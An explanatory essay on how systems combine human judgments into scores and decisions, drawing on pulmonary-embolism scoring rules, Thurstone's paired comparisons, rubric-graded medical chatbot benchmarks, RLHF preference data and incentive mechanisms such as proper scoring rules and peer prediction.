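# Human judgments as inputs to algorithms

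## What it means for a human judgment to be an input

Many systems compute their results from human judgments. A film site averages its viewers' ratings, and a company trains a language model on people's choices between pairs of replies. People make individual judgments, the system stores them, and a procedure written in advance or fitted to data turns them into a score, a ranking or a decision. This reverses the more familiar arrangement, in which software makes a prediction and a doctor, a court or a loan officer decides what to do about it.

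Emergency medicine uses both arrangements in diagnosing pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lung. The clot can be fatal, but its usual signs, chest pain and shortness of breath, have many other causes, and scanning every patient who has them would mean many needless and costly tests. Doctors therefore estimate the probability of a clot first, using scoring rules to help.

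One such rule, the Geneva score, uses only objective clinical variables. *Influence of specific alternative diagnoses on the probability of pulmonary embolism* (Testuz, Le Gal and colleagues, 2006) describes how three hospitals in Switzerland and France used it between 2000 and 2002. The emergency doctor calculated the score and could override it if they disagreed with it.

The Wells score instead includes the doctor's opinion as one of its items. Radiopaedia's *Wells score* lists seven: three points for signs of a clot in the deep veins; one and a half each for a heart rate above 100, recent surgery or immobility, and an earlier clot; one each for coughing blood and cancer; and three if the doctor judges pulmonary embolism more likely than any alternative diagnosis.

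A patient with a heart rate of 110 who had surgery two weeks ago gets three points. The doctor then judges whether a clot is the most likely diagnosis, and the total determines the next test. If the doctor thinks pneumonia is at least as likely, the total stays at three. A total of four or lower counts as "unlikely", and a negative D-dimer (a blood test for the remains of dissolved clots) then rules out embolism without a scan. If the doctor thinks a clot is more likely than anything else, the total rises to six and the patient goes for a scan.

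In an input design, people supply judgments and a combination rule produces the output. A combination rule is any procedure, fixed or learned, that turns recorded judgments and other data into a result. The Wells score is an input design when it is followed exactly. The Geneva score with an override is an adviser design, in which an algorithm recommends and a person makes the final decision. *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Green and Chen, 2019) calls this second arrangement "algorithm-in-the-loop" and gives criminal sentencing with risk scores as an example. The same formula can serve in either design, since a doctor who orders the scan despite a Wells total of three is treating the total as advice. A judge here is anyone whose answer a system records as data, whether crowd worker, user, expert or official, and a case is the thing judged, such as a patient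 or a pair of replies.

The single opinion in the Wells score carries a lot of information. Testuz and colleagues had doctors record, before any diagnostic testing, whether they had another diagnosis in mind and how likely it was. Of the 299 patients whose doctors had no alternative in mind or thought it less likely than a clot, 48% had a clot, compared with 12% of the 614 whose doctors thought an alternative at least as likely. The odds of a clot (patients with one divided by patients without) were more than six times as high in the first group. In the data behind the original Wells score, the corresponding ratio was 6.2 for the opinion alone and 4.6 after adjusting for other variables, so much of the information in the opinion was not already in those variables. Part of it was private information, meaning what a judge knows about a case that is absent from the algorithm's data. For instance,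 the doctors had seen a chest X-ray, which is not an item in the Wells score.

This does not mean that the input design is better here. *Comparison of two clinical prediction rules and implicit assessment* (2002) found no difference in accuracy between the Wells and Geneva scores in 277 emergency patients. Doctors disagreed with the Geneva score in 57 of them, and the version with their overrides was marginally more accurate. According to NEJM Clinician's summary of data on 1,038 French and Belgian patients, a doctor's unaided impression is probably as accurate as a structured score. But *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) reports that in the few settings elsewhere where researchers had tested overrides, people who adjusted a formula's output did worse than the formula.

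### Collecting data and combining them

In 1966 the psychologist Jack Sawyer argued that comparisons of experts with formulas should consider how the data were collected as well as how they were combined, since an expert can be useful for collecting data but poor at combining them. Earlier comparisons, most notably Paul Meehl's, had looked only at combination. *A Test of Sawyer's Model for the Comparison of Predictive Methods* (Pederson, 1974) describes Sawyer's scheme, which classifies each step as mechanical or clinical. Collection is mechanical if rules fixed beforehand leave no room for judgment, as with a psychometric test or a personnel record, and clinical if it relies on an interviewer's or observer's impression. Combination is mechanical if it is done by an equation or scoring system, and clinical if a skilled person decides how much weight to give each item.

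| Source of the data | A person combines them | A rule combines them |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | Pure clinical: an interviewer forms a view and predicts | Trait ratings: an interviewer rates traits, an equation predicts |
| Mechanical collection | Profile interpretation: an expert reads test scores and predicts | Pure statistical: an equation predicts from test scores |
| Both | Clinical composite: an expert weighs interview and tests | Mechanical composite: an equation weighs interview ratings and tests |

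Input designs fall in two cells of the right-hand column, trait ratings and mechanical composite. The Wells score, with six objective items and one opinion, is a mechanical composite. The revised Geneva score is meant to fall in the pure statistical cell. *Prediction of pulmonary embolism in the emergency department* (2006) states the objective as a score independent of physicians' implicit judgment. In an adviser design, a person combines a formula's prediction with other information, so the combining is clinical.

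Sawyer also reviewed 45 studies. According to Pederson, mechanical combination always did at least as well as clinical combination in them, however the data had been collected. The psychologist Robert Holt objected in 1970 that some of the formulas in the survey had never been tested on a new sample, that some outcome measures were poor or contaminated, and that some of the people counted as clinicians were barely qualified to be called that. His more fundamental objection was that calling a whole procedure "statistical" is misleading, because clinical judgment enters everywhere, including the choice of what to predict and which instruments to use.

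There is some truth in this, and Dawes and colleagues, who firmly favor formulas, grant a version of it. They write that virtually every input to a statistical model involves some human coding, and that it is not always clear where coding stops and integration begins. In the Wells score, for example, a doctor who decides that pneumonia is more likely than a clot has already weighed the history, the examination and the X-ray, and perhaps the same racing heart that the score counts separately. Sawyer's distinction still holds if we apply it only to the last step and ask whether a person or a rule combines all the inputs into the output.

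### Three roles for a recorded judgment

A recorded judgment can be a vote. Several judges answer the same question about the same case, and the rule merges their answers into an output of the same kind. For example, a restaurant's star rating can be the average of the stars each reviewer gave it.

A human judgment can also be a variable in a formula, with its own weight alongside other data. The output may then be a different kind of thing from the judgment, as when the input is an opinion about rival diagnoses and the output is a risk category. A common example is a teacher's grade in a university's admissions formula. Dawes and colleagues describe how the psychology department at the University of Oregon screened applicants on a sum of test scores and grade averages. They add that a grade average seems objective only because it is an average of many subjective judgments. The grades are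 first combined as votes, and their average then becomes a variable in the formula.

Finally, a human judgment can serve as a label from which a model learns. Someone who marks an email as junk gives the filter an example, which helps it sort messages that nobody has inspected. The reward models that score a language model's replies during training learn from people's comparisons in much the same way. Labels require people only while the model is learning, whereas votes and variables require a fresh human answer for every new case. Labels therefore take much less human work at scale, but they also leave nobody to judge the case when the model is applied to one unlike those it learned from.

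### From the case to the output

A judge answers a question about the case, and a rule combines the recorded answer with other inputs to produce the output. Errors can arise in the question, the judge's answer, the recording or the rule.

Problems can start with which cases reach the judge. The hospitals that Testuz and colleagues studied enrolled only patients whose symptoms had no other obvious cause, which probably excluded patients with textbook pneumonia and left the confusing cases. Of 67 patients whose doctors thought pneumonia at least as likely as embolism, 18 had a clot. That proportion is unlikely to hold among all patients with pneumonia.

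The question may not capture what the designer wants to know. The Wells item is about relative likelihood, but a doctor worried about how bad it would be to miss a clot could easily answer with that in mind. The judge may also lack the knowledge or attention to answer well, or may have a reason to answer strategically. In the example of the patient with three points, a doctor who wants a scan regardless can get one just by ticking the opinion item.

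The Wells score loses information by giving the same zero points to every alternative diagnosis that is at least as likely as embolism, even though the risk of a clot varies widely among them. When the doctor's alternative was psychiatric, mostly anxiety with hyperventilation, 1 in 55 patients had a clot, compared with 18 in 67 for pneumonia. The difference shows up only because the researchers' form, unlike the Wells score, recorded the name of the diagnosis. But the form asked for only the most likely alternative, and the researchers had to drop 51 patients whose doctors had named more than one.

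The combination rule can give a sound answer the wrong weight, and the right weight is often hard to determine. Douma et al., in *Validity and clinical utility of the simplified Wells rule*, tested a version that gives each of the rule's seven items one point. The doctor's opinion accounts for 3 of the 12.5 possible points in the original rule (24%) and 1 of 7 in the simplified one (14%). The same answers can therefore put a patient in different categories under the two versions, although both had shown similar accuracy in the data used to derive the simplified one.

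Someone may read more into the final output than it supports. Testuz and colleagues conclude that thinking of another diagnosis never lowers the risk enough to rule out embolism without further testing. An output can also alter the event it predicts. If staff on a psychiatric ward expect a patient to become violent and take precautions that prevent it, their correct prediction looks like a false alarm. Dawes and colleagues discuss this objection to a study in which a formula beat clinicians, and reply that those who raised it had no data showing that this had happened.

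### Error, bias and accuracy

Error can only be defined against a reference answer, the answer that counts as correct when someone scores judges or systems. For embolism, Testuz and colleagues used imaging and blood tests with three months of follow-up. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* includes a study of 2,477 emergency patients that relied only on medical records, contact by mail or telephone, and death records a month and a half later. In that study, a small clot that dissolved unnoticed would count as no clot. For a question such as whether a joke is offensive, the reference answer is itself made of judgments, because there is no scan to consult.

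There are two kinds of error, and they need different remedies. Suppose two panels of five people estimate by eye the length of a wound that measures 40 millimetres with a ruler.

- First panel: 34, 46, 38, 43, 39. The average is 40.
- Second panel: 47, 48, 49, 48, 48. The average is 48.

The first panel shows random error, which scatters answers on both sides of the truth. The second shows systematic bias, a shared error of 8 millimetres in one direction. If judges share a bias *b* and their remaining errors are independent with standard deviation *σ*, the expected squared error of the average of *n* judges is *b*² + *σ*²/*n*, so adding judges reduces the random error but not the bias. Independence is a strong assumption, because judges who confer or who learned from the same textbook tend to make the same mistakes.

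How much a constant bias matters depends on how the judgments are used. If an algorithm counts the second panel's answers as votes, it puts the wound at 48 millimetres, which is 8 millimetres too long. A model trained on such answers as labels learns to overstate every wound by the same amount. When the answers are a variable in a formula fitted to actual outcomes, the bias may do no harm, because the fitting adjusts for the constant 8 millimetres and the formula still uses whether one wound is longer than another.

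Reliability is how consistently the same case receives the same judgment. The second panel is more reliable than the first but further from the truth. Real expert panels can be much less consistent. In *The reproducibility of manual RV/LV ratio measurement on CT pulmonary angiography*, 14 radiologists and trainees looked at 20 lung scans and judged whether the right side of the heart was working poorly. Their agreement was 0.42 on the kappa scale, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The three heart specialists agreed least among themselves (0.29) and the five trainees most (0.55), but with so few readers these figures are rough and their margins of error overlap.

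A recorded judgment is valid to the extent that it measures what its user thinks it measures. Interviewers might agree perfectly on which candidates are likeable even though likeability is unrelated to job performance. Dawes and colleagues recommend entering even such a subjective rating into the formula, because one can then check how well it predicts.

Calibration applies to judgments stated as probabilities. It is the agreement between those probabilities and how often the events occur, so about one in ten of the patients to whom a doctor gives a 10% chance of a clot should have one. Verbal categories correspond less precisely to frequencies. In *Comparison of two clinical prediction rules and implicit assessment*, between 67% and 91% of patients rated as having a "high" probability of embolism had one, depending on the method that assigned the rating. Good calibration also does not ensure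 that a judgment distinguishes between patients. Of the 913 patients whom Testuz and colleagues analysed, 24% had a clot. A doctor who gave every one of them a 24% chance would have been perfectly calibrated, but the estimates would not have helped in choosing whom to scan.

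## The question the judge answers

A judge can answer only in the form the designer provides. Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether he should worry about chest pain after a run, and a company wants a nurse's opinion of the reply. The company could ask the nurse to label the reply, score it, compare it with another reply, estimate the chance that a heart specialist would approve of it, or check it against a checklist. Each of these tasks would give the company different data about the same reply.

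| Format | Example of an answer | What it discards | Errors it invites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category label | "Unsafe" | How unsafe, and how sure the nurse is | Arbitrary choices near the boundary |
| Rating scale | 5 out of 7 | The reasons for the score | Personal habits in using the scale |
| Pairwise comparison | Reply A is better than reply B | How much better, and whether either is any good | A preference for the first reply shown, or the longer one |
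| Probability or quantile | 70% chance that a specialist would approve | How much evidence the estimate rests on | Overconfidence and round numbers |
| Rubric (a list of criteria) | "Says to call an ambulance if the pain spreads": met | Anything the list omits | Criteria that miss what matters |

Labels are quick to give and easy to count, but they sort gradual differences into separate categories. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites a study of pathologists reading breast biopsies. Agreement was 75.3% overall but only 48% for borderline cases of atypia, in which cells look abnormal but not clearly cancerous.

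Rating scales record degrees of quality, but people use them differently. Say a generous nurse would give reply A a 6 and reply B a 5, while a strict nurse would give them a 4 and a 2. Both prefer A. If the generous nurse sees only B and the strict nurse sees only A, B gets the higher score.

Asking a nurse to compare two replies avoids this problem because the nurse's generosity applies to both. But a comparison produces a winner even when both replies are dangerous, and judges may favor whichever reply they read first. Showing the replies in random order spreads that advantage evenly, but it doesn't correct for a shared preference for long replies.

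Probabilities suit questions that a later event will settle. For a quantity, such as tomorrow's hospital admissions, the designer can ask for quantiles, which are the numbers that the judge thinks admissions have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of falling below. Some systems ask instead for an adjustment to an existing forecast. A stated probability doesn't show how much evidence the judge has, since a judge who says 50% may have weighed strong evidence on both sides or may have no idea.

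### Thurstone's case for comparisons

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone showed how to get a numerical scale from comparisons alone. For *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values*, he gave 266 University of Chicago students all 171 possible pairs of 19 crimes. The students underlined the more serious crime in each pair and had to pick one even if they were guessing.

The scale comes from how divided the judges are. If 90% of them think crime A is worse than crime B, and 55% think B is worse than crime C, then A and B are further apart than B and C. To put numbers on the distances, Thurstone assumed that each crime's perceived seriousness varies around an average and that the variation follows a normal curve. If the variations are also independent, the share of judges who rank crime 1 above crime 2 is

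*p* = Φ((*S*₁ − *S*₂) / √(*σ*₁² + *σ*₂²))

where *S* is a crime's average seriousness, *σ* is how much its perceived seriousness varies, and Φ gives the area under the normal curve up to that point. With equal variation for every crime, 90% corresponds to a distance of 1.28 units and 55% to 0.13, so A is about ten times as far from B as B is from C. None of the judges has had to supply a number.

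Thurstone's fitted scale put seduction (then a crime) at 2.273 and forgery at 1.562, with variations of 0.438 and 0.613. From these values, the formula predicts that 83% of students would call seduction worse, and 82% did. Some other predictions were off by 6 or 7 percentage points, and a few by 8 or 9. Because he had fitted the scale to these same answers, the results show that one scale could summarise them reasonably well, but not how well it would predict new ones.

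Comparisons appealed to Thurstone because of their complete independence from physical measurement, which he called the method's main characteristic in *The Measurement of Value*. An experimenter who asks which of two objects feels heavier can check the answer by weighing them, but the seriousness of a crime has no physical measure. The variation in people's judgments supplies the unit instead. Comparisons also provide a check, because a single scale will predict the vote shares badly if they don't fit one. The Bradley-Terry model, a common way to fit comparisons between chatbot replies, uses much the same idea.

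But the method depends on disagreement. If every judge says that murder is worse than littering, the formula gives no finite distance between them. It also works badly when judges split into opposing groups. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, Thurstone thought the normal curve was a safe assumption for a group unless prejudices split it, and he later gave oysters as a food for which the assumption would probably fail. If half of a group loves oysters and half hates them, a 50% vote for oysters over bread looks like mild indifference. The scale can also contradict a direct vote. In the crime study, 56% of students called homicide worse than rape, but rape ranked as more serious once Thurstone took the comparisons with other crimes into account.

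### Project Lily

Real systems often combine formats. Cox reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (September 2026), citing leaked documents, that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the replies. According to International Business Times Australia's *Inside Project Lily*, a contractor reads an excerpt of a conversation, writes a summary of what the user was trying to do, then criticises several versions of ChatGPT's reply and rates them from one to seven.

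The written answers help explain the ratings. Suppose a user complains that a landlord has kept a deposit. One judge thinks the user wants legal advice and gives a list of legal steps a 6, while another thinks the user wants sympathy and gives it a 2. From the scores alone, the second judge just looks stricter, but the written answers show that the two disagreed about what the user wanted. Each judge also rates several replies to the same conversation, so a designer can use the order of those ratings and ignore how generous the judge is.

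What a rating means also depends on the instructions. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* describes reviewers checking whether a reply answers the question and whether it overuses emojis, flattery, a patronizing tone or "AI-speak". ChatGPT may write "I found some information" but may not claim personal experience, such as experience as a chef. Reviewers flag obvious mistakes but do not otherwise grade factual accuracy. A well-written reply with a subtle error could get a 7, so the ratings do not measure overall quality. One reviewer said that the guidelines kept changing and often contradicted themselves, so the same score may mean different things from month to month.

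The interface also creates a privacy problem, because the context that helps a judge work out what a user wants can also reveal who the user is. Judges see no usernames, and a filter removes details such as names, addresses and phone numbers. But they see a summary of the user's past chats, which can include a location. OpenAI also acknowledged to 404 Media, which published Cox's report, that the filter can miss unusual identifying details, particularly in short conversations. Some users had asked ChatGPT to keep what they told it secret.

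International Business Times Australia reports that the setting that makes chats eligible for review is on by default for Free, Plus and Pro accounts, and that switching it off does not protect earlier conversations. After the story came out, OpenAI pointed to a page saying that humans may review content to improve its models. A reviewer told Cox that users probably had no idea. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) notes that Europe's top court ruled in 2025 that the company collecting the data must tell users.

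### HealthBench

A rubric breaks one large judgment into many small ones. HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 test of medical chatbots, contains 5,000 health conversations, for which 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria. A model grader, an AI model that judges in place of a human, marks each criterion as met or unmet. The score is the points earned divided by the maximum possible.

For the man with chest pain, a rubric might give 10 points for telling him when to call an ambulance and 5 for asking about his heart history, and take away 8 for saying that pain after exercise is always muscular. A reply that tells him when to call an ambulance but also makes the claim about muscular pain gets 2 points out of 15, or 13%. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), which used HealthBench's rubrics to grade the AI summaries in Google's search results, counted 12,218 criteria for content to avoid among 41,180 criteria.

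The main advantage is that experts write their judgments down once. As *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026) argues, physicians cannot review every new version of a model, but software can apply their criteria to any number of outputs without taking more of their time.

To check the grading, OpenAI had physicians judge whether replies met the criteria, usually with two physicians for each combination of conversation, reply and criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed the resulting 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians and found that the physicians disagreed in 22.5% of 29,511 cases. These judgments cover only 34 criteria that recur across conversations, so they provide little evidence about agreement on the thousands of criteria that were each written for a single conversation.

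*Does the Citation Matter?* found that, in a sample of 3,000 examples, the model grader, GPT-4.1, agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another. Its macro-F1 was 0.707, compared with 0.681 for physicians. Macro-F1 is an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to met and unmet criteria. The equal weighting matters because physicians marked 77% of criteria as met, so a grader that marked everything as met would agree with 77% of their judgments but have a macro-F1 of only about 0.44.

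Rubrics seem to have largely solved the problem of some judges being stricter than others in this case. Differences between physicians explained 2.4% of the variation in marks, and differences between criteria explained 15.8%. Borgohain and Mariathas interpret the other 81.8% as noise in how physicians respond to particular cases. That is probably too pessimistic, because their model has no term for the reply itself, so the remainder must include real differences between replies that met a criterion and replies that did not.

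Their more useful finding is that the odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high when a conversation lacked information or had ambiguous wording, but no higher when the medicine itself was uncertain. Missing context explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, but designers can address it. In a system like Project Lily, that would mean showing judges more of the user's history, which would further reduce the user's privacy.

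Vague replies are another source of disagreement. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, found that physicians often split over replies that were plausible overall but did not explicitly state details such as follow-up plans or emergency thresholds. In *MedRealMM* (2026), which tests Chinese medical consultations, physicians and GPT-5 agreed less about good content (0.77 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement) than about bad content (0.92), apparently because physicians gave credit for good content more readily than GPT-5 did.

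Writing criteria carefully can prevent some errors. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), physicians merged or split overlapping criteria so that no medical claim would count twice. But agreement about the listed criteria doesn't show what the list leaves out. A reply that invents a drug dose can get full marks if no criterion mentions doses, and a longer reply has more chances to meet the criteria for good content.

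### Whether there is a preference to record

Every format assumes that the judge has an answer to give. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that this is often false for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains language models on people's ratings of replies or choices between them. They start from survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that people asked the same question months apart gave almost unrelated answers on several issues. Later experiments found that people may choose A over B and then give B the higher score, or change their choice when a "90% survival rate" is reworded as a "10% mortality rate".

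Ghafouri and colleagues sort answers into four categories, each with its own remedy:

- A non-attitude comes from someone who has no preference but has to answer anyway. Designers should drop it or give it less weight.
- A constructed preference is one that the judge forms on the spot from whatever stands out. Designers should improve the question and treat the answer with caution.
- A measurement artifact comes from a failure of the task, such as a judge misreading it. Designers should fix the task or screen the judges.
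- A genuine preference reflects the judge's values or tastes, even if they are not fully settled. Designers can train on it.

One proposal for telling these apart is to ask the same question again later, reword it, change the order of the options, and ask other questions about the same value. These checks would not reveal that two judges consistently mean different things by "helpful", such as "informative" and "comforting". Finding that problem takes interviews or a statistical comparison of how different groups answer.

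They then looked for inconsistent scores in two datasets that use a scale from 0 to 100. In PRISM, where people score chatbot replies, the same person's scores for near-identical material differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 pairs. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" three times, at 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, where people score how harmful a request is, one person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

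These results show that the problem exists, but not that most preference data fail to reflect real preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues classify 57% of the inconsistent answers they examined in PRISM as non-attitudes, but this is 25 of 44 cases that they selected because the scores differed. The scores in about 80% of the original pairs differed by less than 15 points. Ghafouri and colleagues also used the content to decide the category, so their finding that inconsistent scores for generic content were all non-attitudes is partly true by definition. The PluriHarms analysis covers only seven pairs of requests. In the four pairs where one request was clearly worse, only 8% of answers reversed the expected order by more than 15 points, which suggests that people's rankings are steadier than their scores.

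People can also have a preference and still answer inconsistently. Thurstone built his scale on the fact that people give different answers on different occasions, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who chooses A over B 75% of the time has a weak preference that a model can reasonably learn. They are concerned about answers that reflect no preference, or that change with wording and order.

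The most worrying result is that judges' inconsistency may not average out. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the judges gave harm scores about 13 points lower than the more consistent half, and removing the most inconsistent judges changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. The scale's upper limit may partly explain this pattern, because a judge who scores nearly everything close to 100 will look consistent however the requests are worded.

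The best evidence against the broad version of the argument is that people's answers are fairly predictable. Borgohain and Mariathas cite work in which language models agreed with human judges more than 80% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with one another, which could not happen if most of the answers were arbitrary. This agreement is weaker evidence against artifacts. If most judges choose the longer reply because it looks thorough, a model can predict their choices well without learning which reply helped the user.

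Preference data probably contain a real signal when one reply is clearly better, as Ghafouri and colleagues accept. Their case is stronger for contested questions, such as whether a reply about politics is neutral. Repeating a few questions would take little extra work and would show how stable the answers in a given dataset are. It is not yet known whether removing or down-weighting unstable answers produces a better reward model.

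## Getting honest and careful answers

People don't always make the effort to form a clear opinion, or report the one they have. Someone paid a fixed sum per label earns more by clicking quickly, and a chatbot company's employee has a reason to vote for the company's own model regardless of what it wrote. Designers can counter both problems most easily when they can check the answers later.

### Cases with a known answer

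The simplest check is to hide test questions among the real ones. A company collecting labels for 100 skin photographs, benign or malignant, might include ten whose diagnosis a biopsy has already confirmed and reject the work of anyone who mislabels more than one of them. Someone clicking at random would pass about 1% of the time. But a test this short also rejects some good judges, since someone who is right 95% of the time would fail it about 9% of the time.

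The choice of test questions matters too. If nine of the ten photographs are benign, a judge who labels everything benign passes. Judges may also learn to recognise questions that keep reappearing. Because questions with undisputed answers tend to be easy, passing shows that a judge is paying attention but is weaker evidence of how they handle hard cases.

For judgments stated as probabilities, the designer can use a proper scoring rule, under which judges expect their best score when they report exactly what they believe. The Brier score is an example. If a judge reports a probability *q*, the score is (1 − *q*)² if the event happens and *q*² if it doesn't, and lower is better. A judge who actually believes the probability is *p* expects a score of

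*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The report does not affect the last term. The term (*q* − *p*)² is zero when *q* equals *p* and positive otherwise, so no other report does as well as the honest one.

Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has a 70% chance of returning to hospital within a month. If the score is the squared difference between the report and the outcome (1 if the patient returns, 0 if not), and lower is better, the doctor expects a score of 0.21 for reporting 70%, 0.25 for 90% and 0.30 for 100%. Using the absolute difference instead would encourage exaggeration, because the doctor would expect 0.42 for reporting 70% and only 0.30 for 100%.

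The Brier score also rewards effort. A doctor who hasn't read the notes and says 50% expects a score of 0.25, while one who has read them and can honestly say 90% expects 0.09. If reading the notes takes half an hour, the payment for the better score has to be worth half an hour of the doctor's time.

The proof assumes that judges want the best average score, but a prize for the top forecaster gives them a reason to try to beat the others instead. Suppose nine people report 70% on a single question, and a tenth also believes the event is 70% likely. Reporting 70% would only let the tenth person share the prize, while reporting 100% would, by their own estimate, give them a 70% chance of winning it outright. Instead of awarding a single prize, some expert panels use past scores to weight each expert's judgments.

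### Cases without one

Many questions, such as whether a review was fair, never get a confirmed answer that judges can be scored against. Peer prediction, which *Buying Private Data without Verification* (2014) credits to Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, compares judges with one another instead. It uses one judge's answer to predict another's and pays the first judge according to how good the prediction is.

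Paying judges to agree with each other can reward dishonest answers. Suppose two radiologists read the same scans and nobody does a biopsy to check their answers. When the first thinks a tumour is malignant, the second says "malignant" 40% of the time. When the first thinks it is benign, the second says "malignant" 10% of the time. If they are paid for agreement, the first radiologist does better to say "benign" even when she thinks the tumour is malignant, because her colleague will say "benign" 60% of the time.

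Peer prediction converts a reader's answer of "malignant" into a 40% forecast that a colleague will say "malignant", and an answer of "benign" into a 10% forecast. The reader then receives the forecast's Brier score, where lower is better. A reader who sees a malignant tumour believes the 40% forecast, and so expects a score of 0.24 for saying "malignant" and 0.33 for saying "benign". Answering honestly is therefore better, as long as the colleague is honest too.

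But both readers could also say "benign" every time without looking at the scans. Each would then score 0.01, much better than the 0.11 that two honest readers would average, and neither could gain by becoming honest alone. Game theorists call this an equilibrium, and this one is uninformative because the answers don't depend on the scans. In *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016) note that truth-telling is typically not the best-paid equilibrium. They show how to change the payments so that it is for questions with two possible answers.

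*Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016) names these rival equilibria as one of two main reasons few people use peer prediction in practice. The other is that the designer has to know figures like the 40% and 10% in advance. The paper also cites laboratory experiments in which people did not always tell the truth under such payments.

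Later designs compare answers across many cases. *Securely Trading Unverifiable Information without Trust* (2019) describes paying each hospital for the mutual information between its labels and another hospital's, which measures how much one set of labels helps in guessing the other. A hospital that calls every scan benign earns nothing. Collusion is harder to prevent. If the hospitals agreed to call every scan with a bright background malignant, their labels would match and vary from scan to scan, so they would collect the payment without looking for a tumour.

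In the Bayesian truth serum, another scheme for questions without a reference answer, judges give their own answer and predict how everyone else will answer. The scheme scores predictions for accuracy, and it scores each answer by the logarithm of its actual share of votes divided by its predicted share. If 30% of critics call a film a masterpiece when the critics had predicted 20%, each critic who called it one gets ln(0.30/0.20) = 0.41 for that answer, and each of the others gets ln(0.70/0.80) = −0.13.

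Honest answers earn judges more because people's own opinions are evidence about what others think. A critic who loved the film will expect more people to have loved it than the other critics expect, so they will expect "masterpiece" to be a more common answer than predicted. The designer doesn't need any figures in advance because the judges supply them. According to *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (2016), truth-telling is an equilibrium when the number of judges is infinite, and it pays at least as much in total as any other equilibrium. But real panels are finite, and a dishonest equilibrium could pay the same.

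### The surprisingly popular answer

The same two questions can help find the right answer. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, proposed choosing the answer that is more popular than people predicted. They illustrate this by asking whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes because it is a large, famous city in the state, but the capital is Harrisburg.

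In their simplified model, 60% of people say yes in the real world, and 90% would say yes in a world where Philadelphia really was the capital. People know both figures but not which world they live in. If they start out thinking the two worlds equally likely, the rest follows from Bayes' rule:

- A person who votes yes puts a 60% chance on Philadelphia being the capital, and so predicts that 78% of people will vote yes (0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 60%).
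- A person who votes no puts the chance at 20% and predicts that 66% will vote yes.
- With 60 yes voters and 40 no voters, the average prediction is about 73%.

Only 60% vote yes, so "yes" gets fewer votes than predicted and the rule picks "no". Weighting the votes by confidence would still pick "yes", with 60 × 0.6 = 36 against 40 × 0.8 = 32 for "no". Prelec and colleagues also prove that two questions can have the same votes and confidences but different right answers, so no rule that uses only votes and confidences can always be right.

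They tested the rule on 490 items: state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions that dermatologists judged benign or malignant, and the market prices of artworks. It made 21% fewer errors than majority vote. On the items where people had also stated their confidence, it made 24% fewer errors than confidence-weighted voting and 22% fewer than picking the answer with the highest average confidence, though the latter difference could be due to chance.

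The gains varied widely by subject. Errors fell by 48% for state capitals, where a famous city can mislead most people, but by only 14% for general knowledge. People in the general knowledge study mostly predicted nearly even splits, which gave the rule few chances to overturn a majority. In the art study, the average professional had a 30% chance of pricing a $100,000 work above $30,000, but a majority of the professionals did so only 10% of the time. Each of them knew that expensive works are rare and allowed for it, so the vote counted that knowledge many times. The surprisingly popular rule corrected for this by requiring only about 25% of votes to call a work expensive.

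The rule can't supply knowledge that nobody on the panel has. It is also easy to manipulate, because people can help their favorite answer by predicting that few others will choose it. To discourage this, Prelec and colleagues suggest using the truth serum to pay people for accurate predictions.

### Judges who want a particular result

Payment works less well on judges who care about the algorithm's output. *Buying Private Data without Verification* points out that peer prediction researchers usually assume judges care about their payment but not about how their answers are used. This assumption is a poor fit for an activist rating a chatbot's political replies or a restaurant owner reviewing a rival.

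When ratings are averaged, judges who want the result to match their own opinion can benefit from exaggerating. If four judges rate a reply 4 out of 10 and a fifth thinks it deserves 6, an honest answer from the fifth gives an average of 4.4. Answering 10 instead raises the average to 5.2, which is closer to the 6 they want. The median is 4 in both cases, so exaggerating wouldn't help them if the median were used.

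Exaggeration can be less obvious when a system uses people's comparisons to learn what they value. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two judges and two options. Suppose one judge cares only about brevity and the other only about warmth, and the system picks the reply with the highest total value.

| | Reply A (fairly brief, fairly warm) | Reply B (very brief, not warm) |
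|---|---|---|
| Brevity judge, honest | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Warmth judge, honest | 0.50 | 0 |
| Total | **1.00** | 0.75 |
| Brevity judge, pretending to dislike warmth | 0 | 0.75 |
| Warmth judge, honest | 0.50 | 0 |
| Total | 0.50 | **0.75** |

The first judge gets the reply they prefer by pretending to dislike warmth, which leaves the other judge worse off. The damage can be much greater with more judges. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that one strategic judge can, in the worst case, make an existing method's output almost arbitrarily bad for the group.

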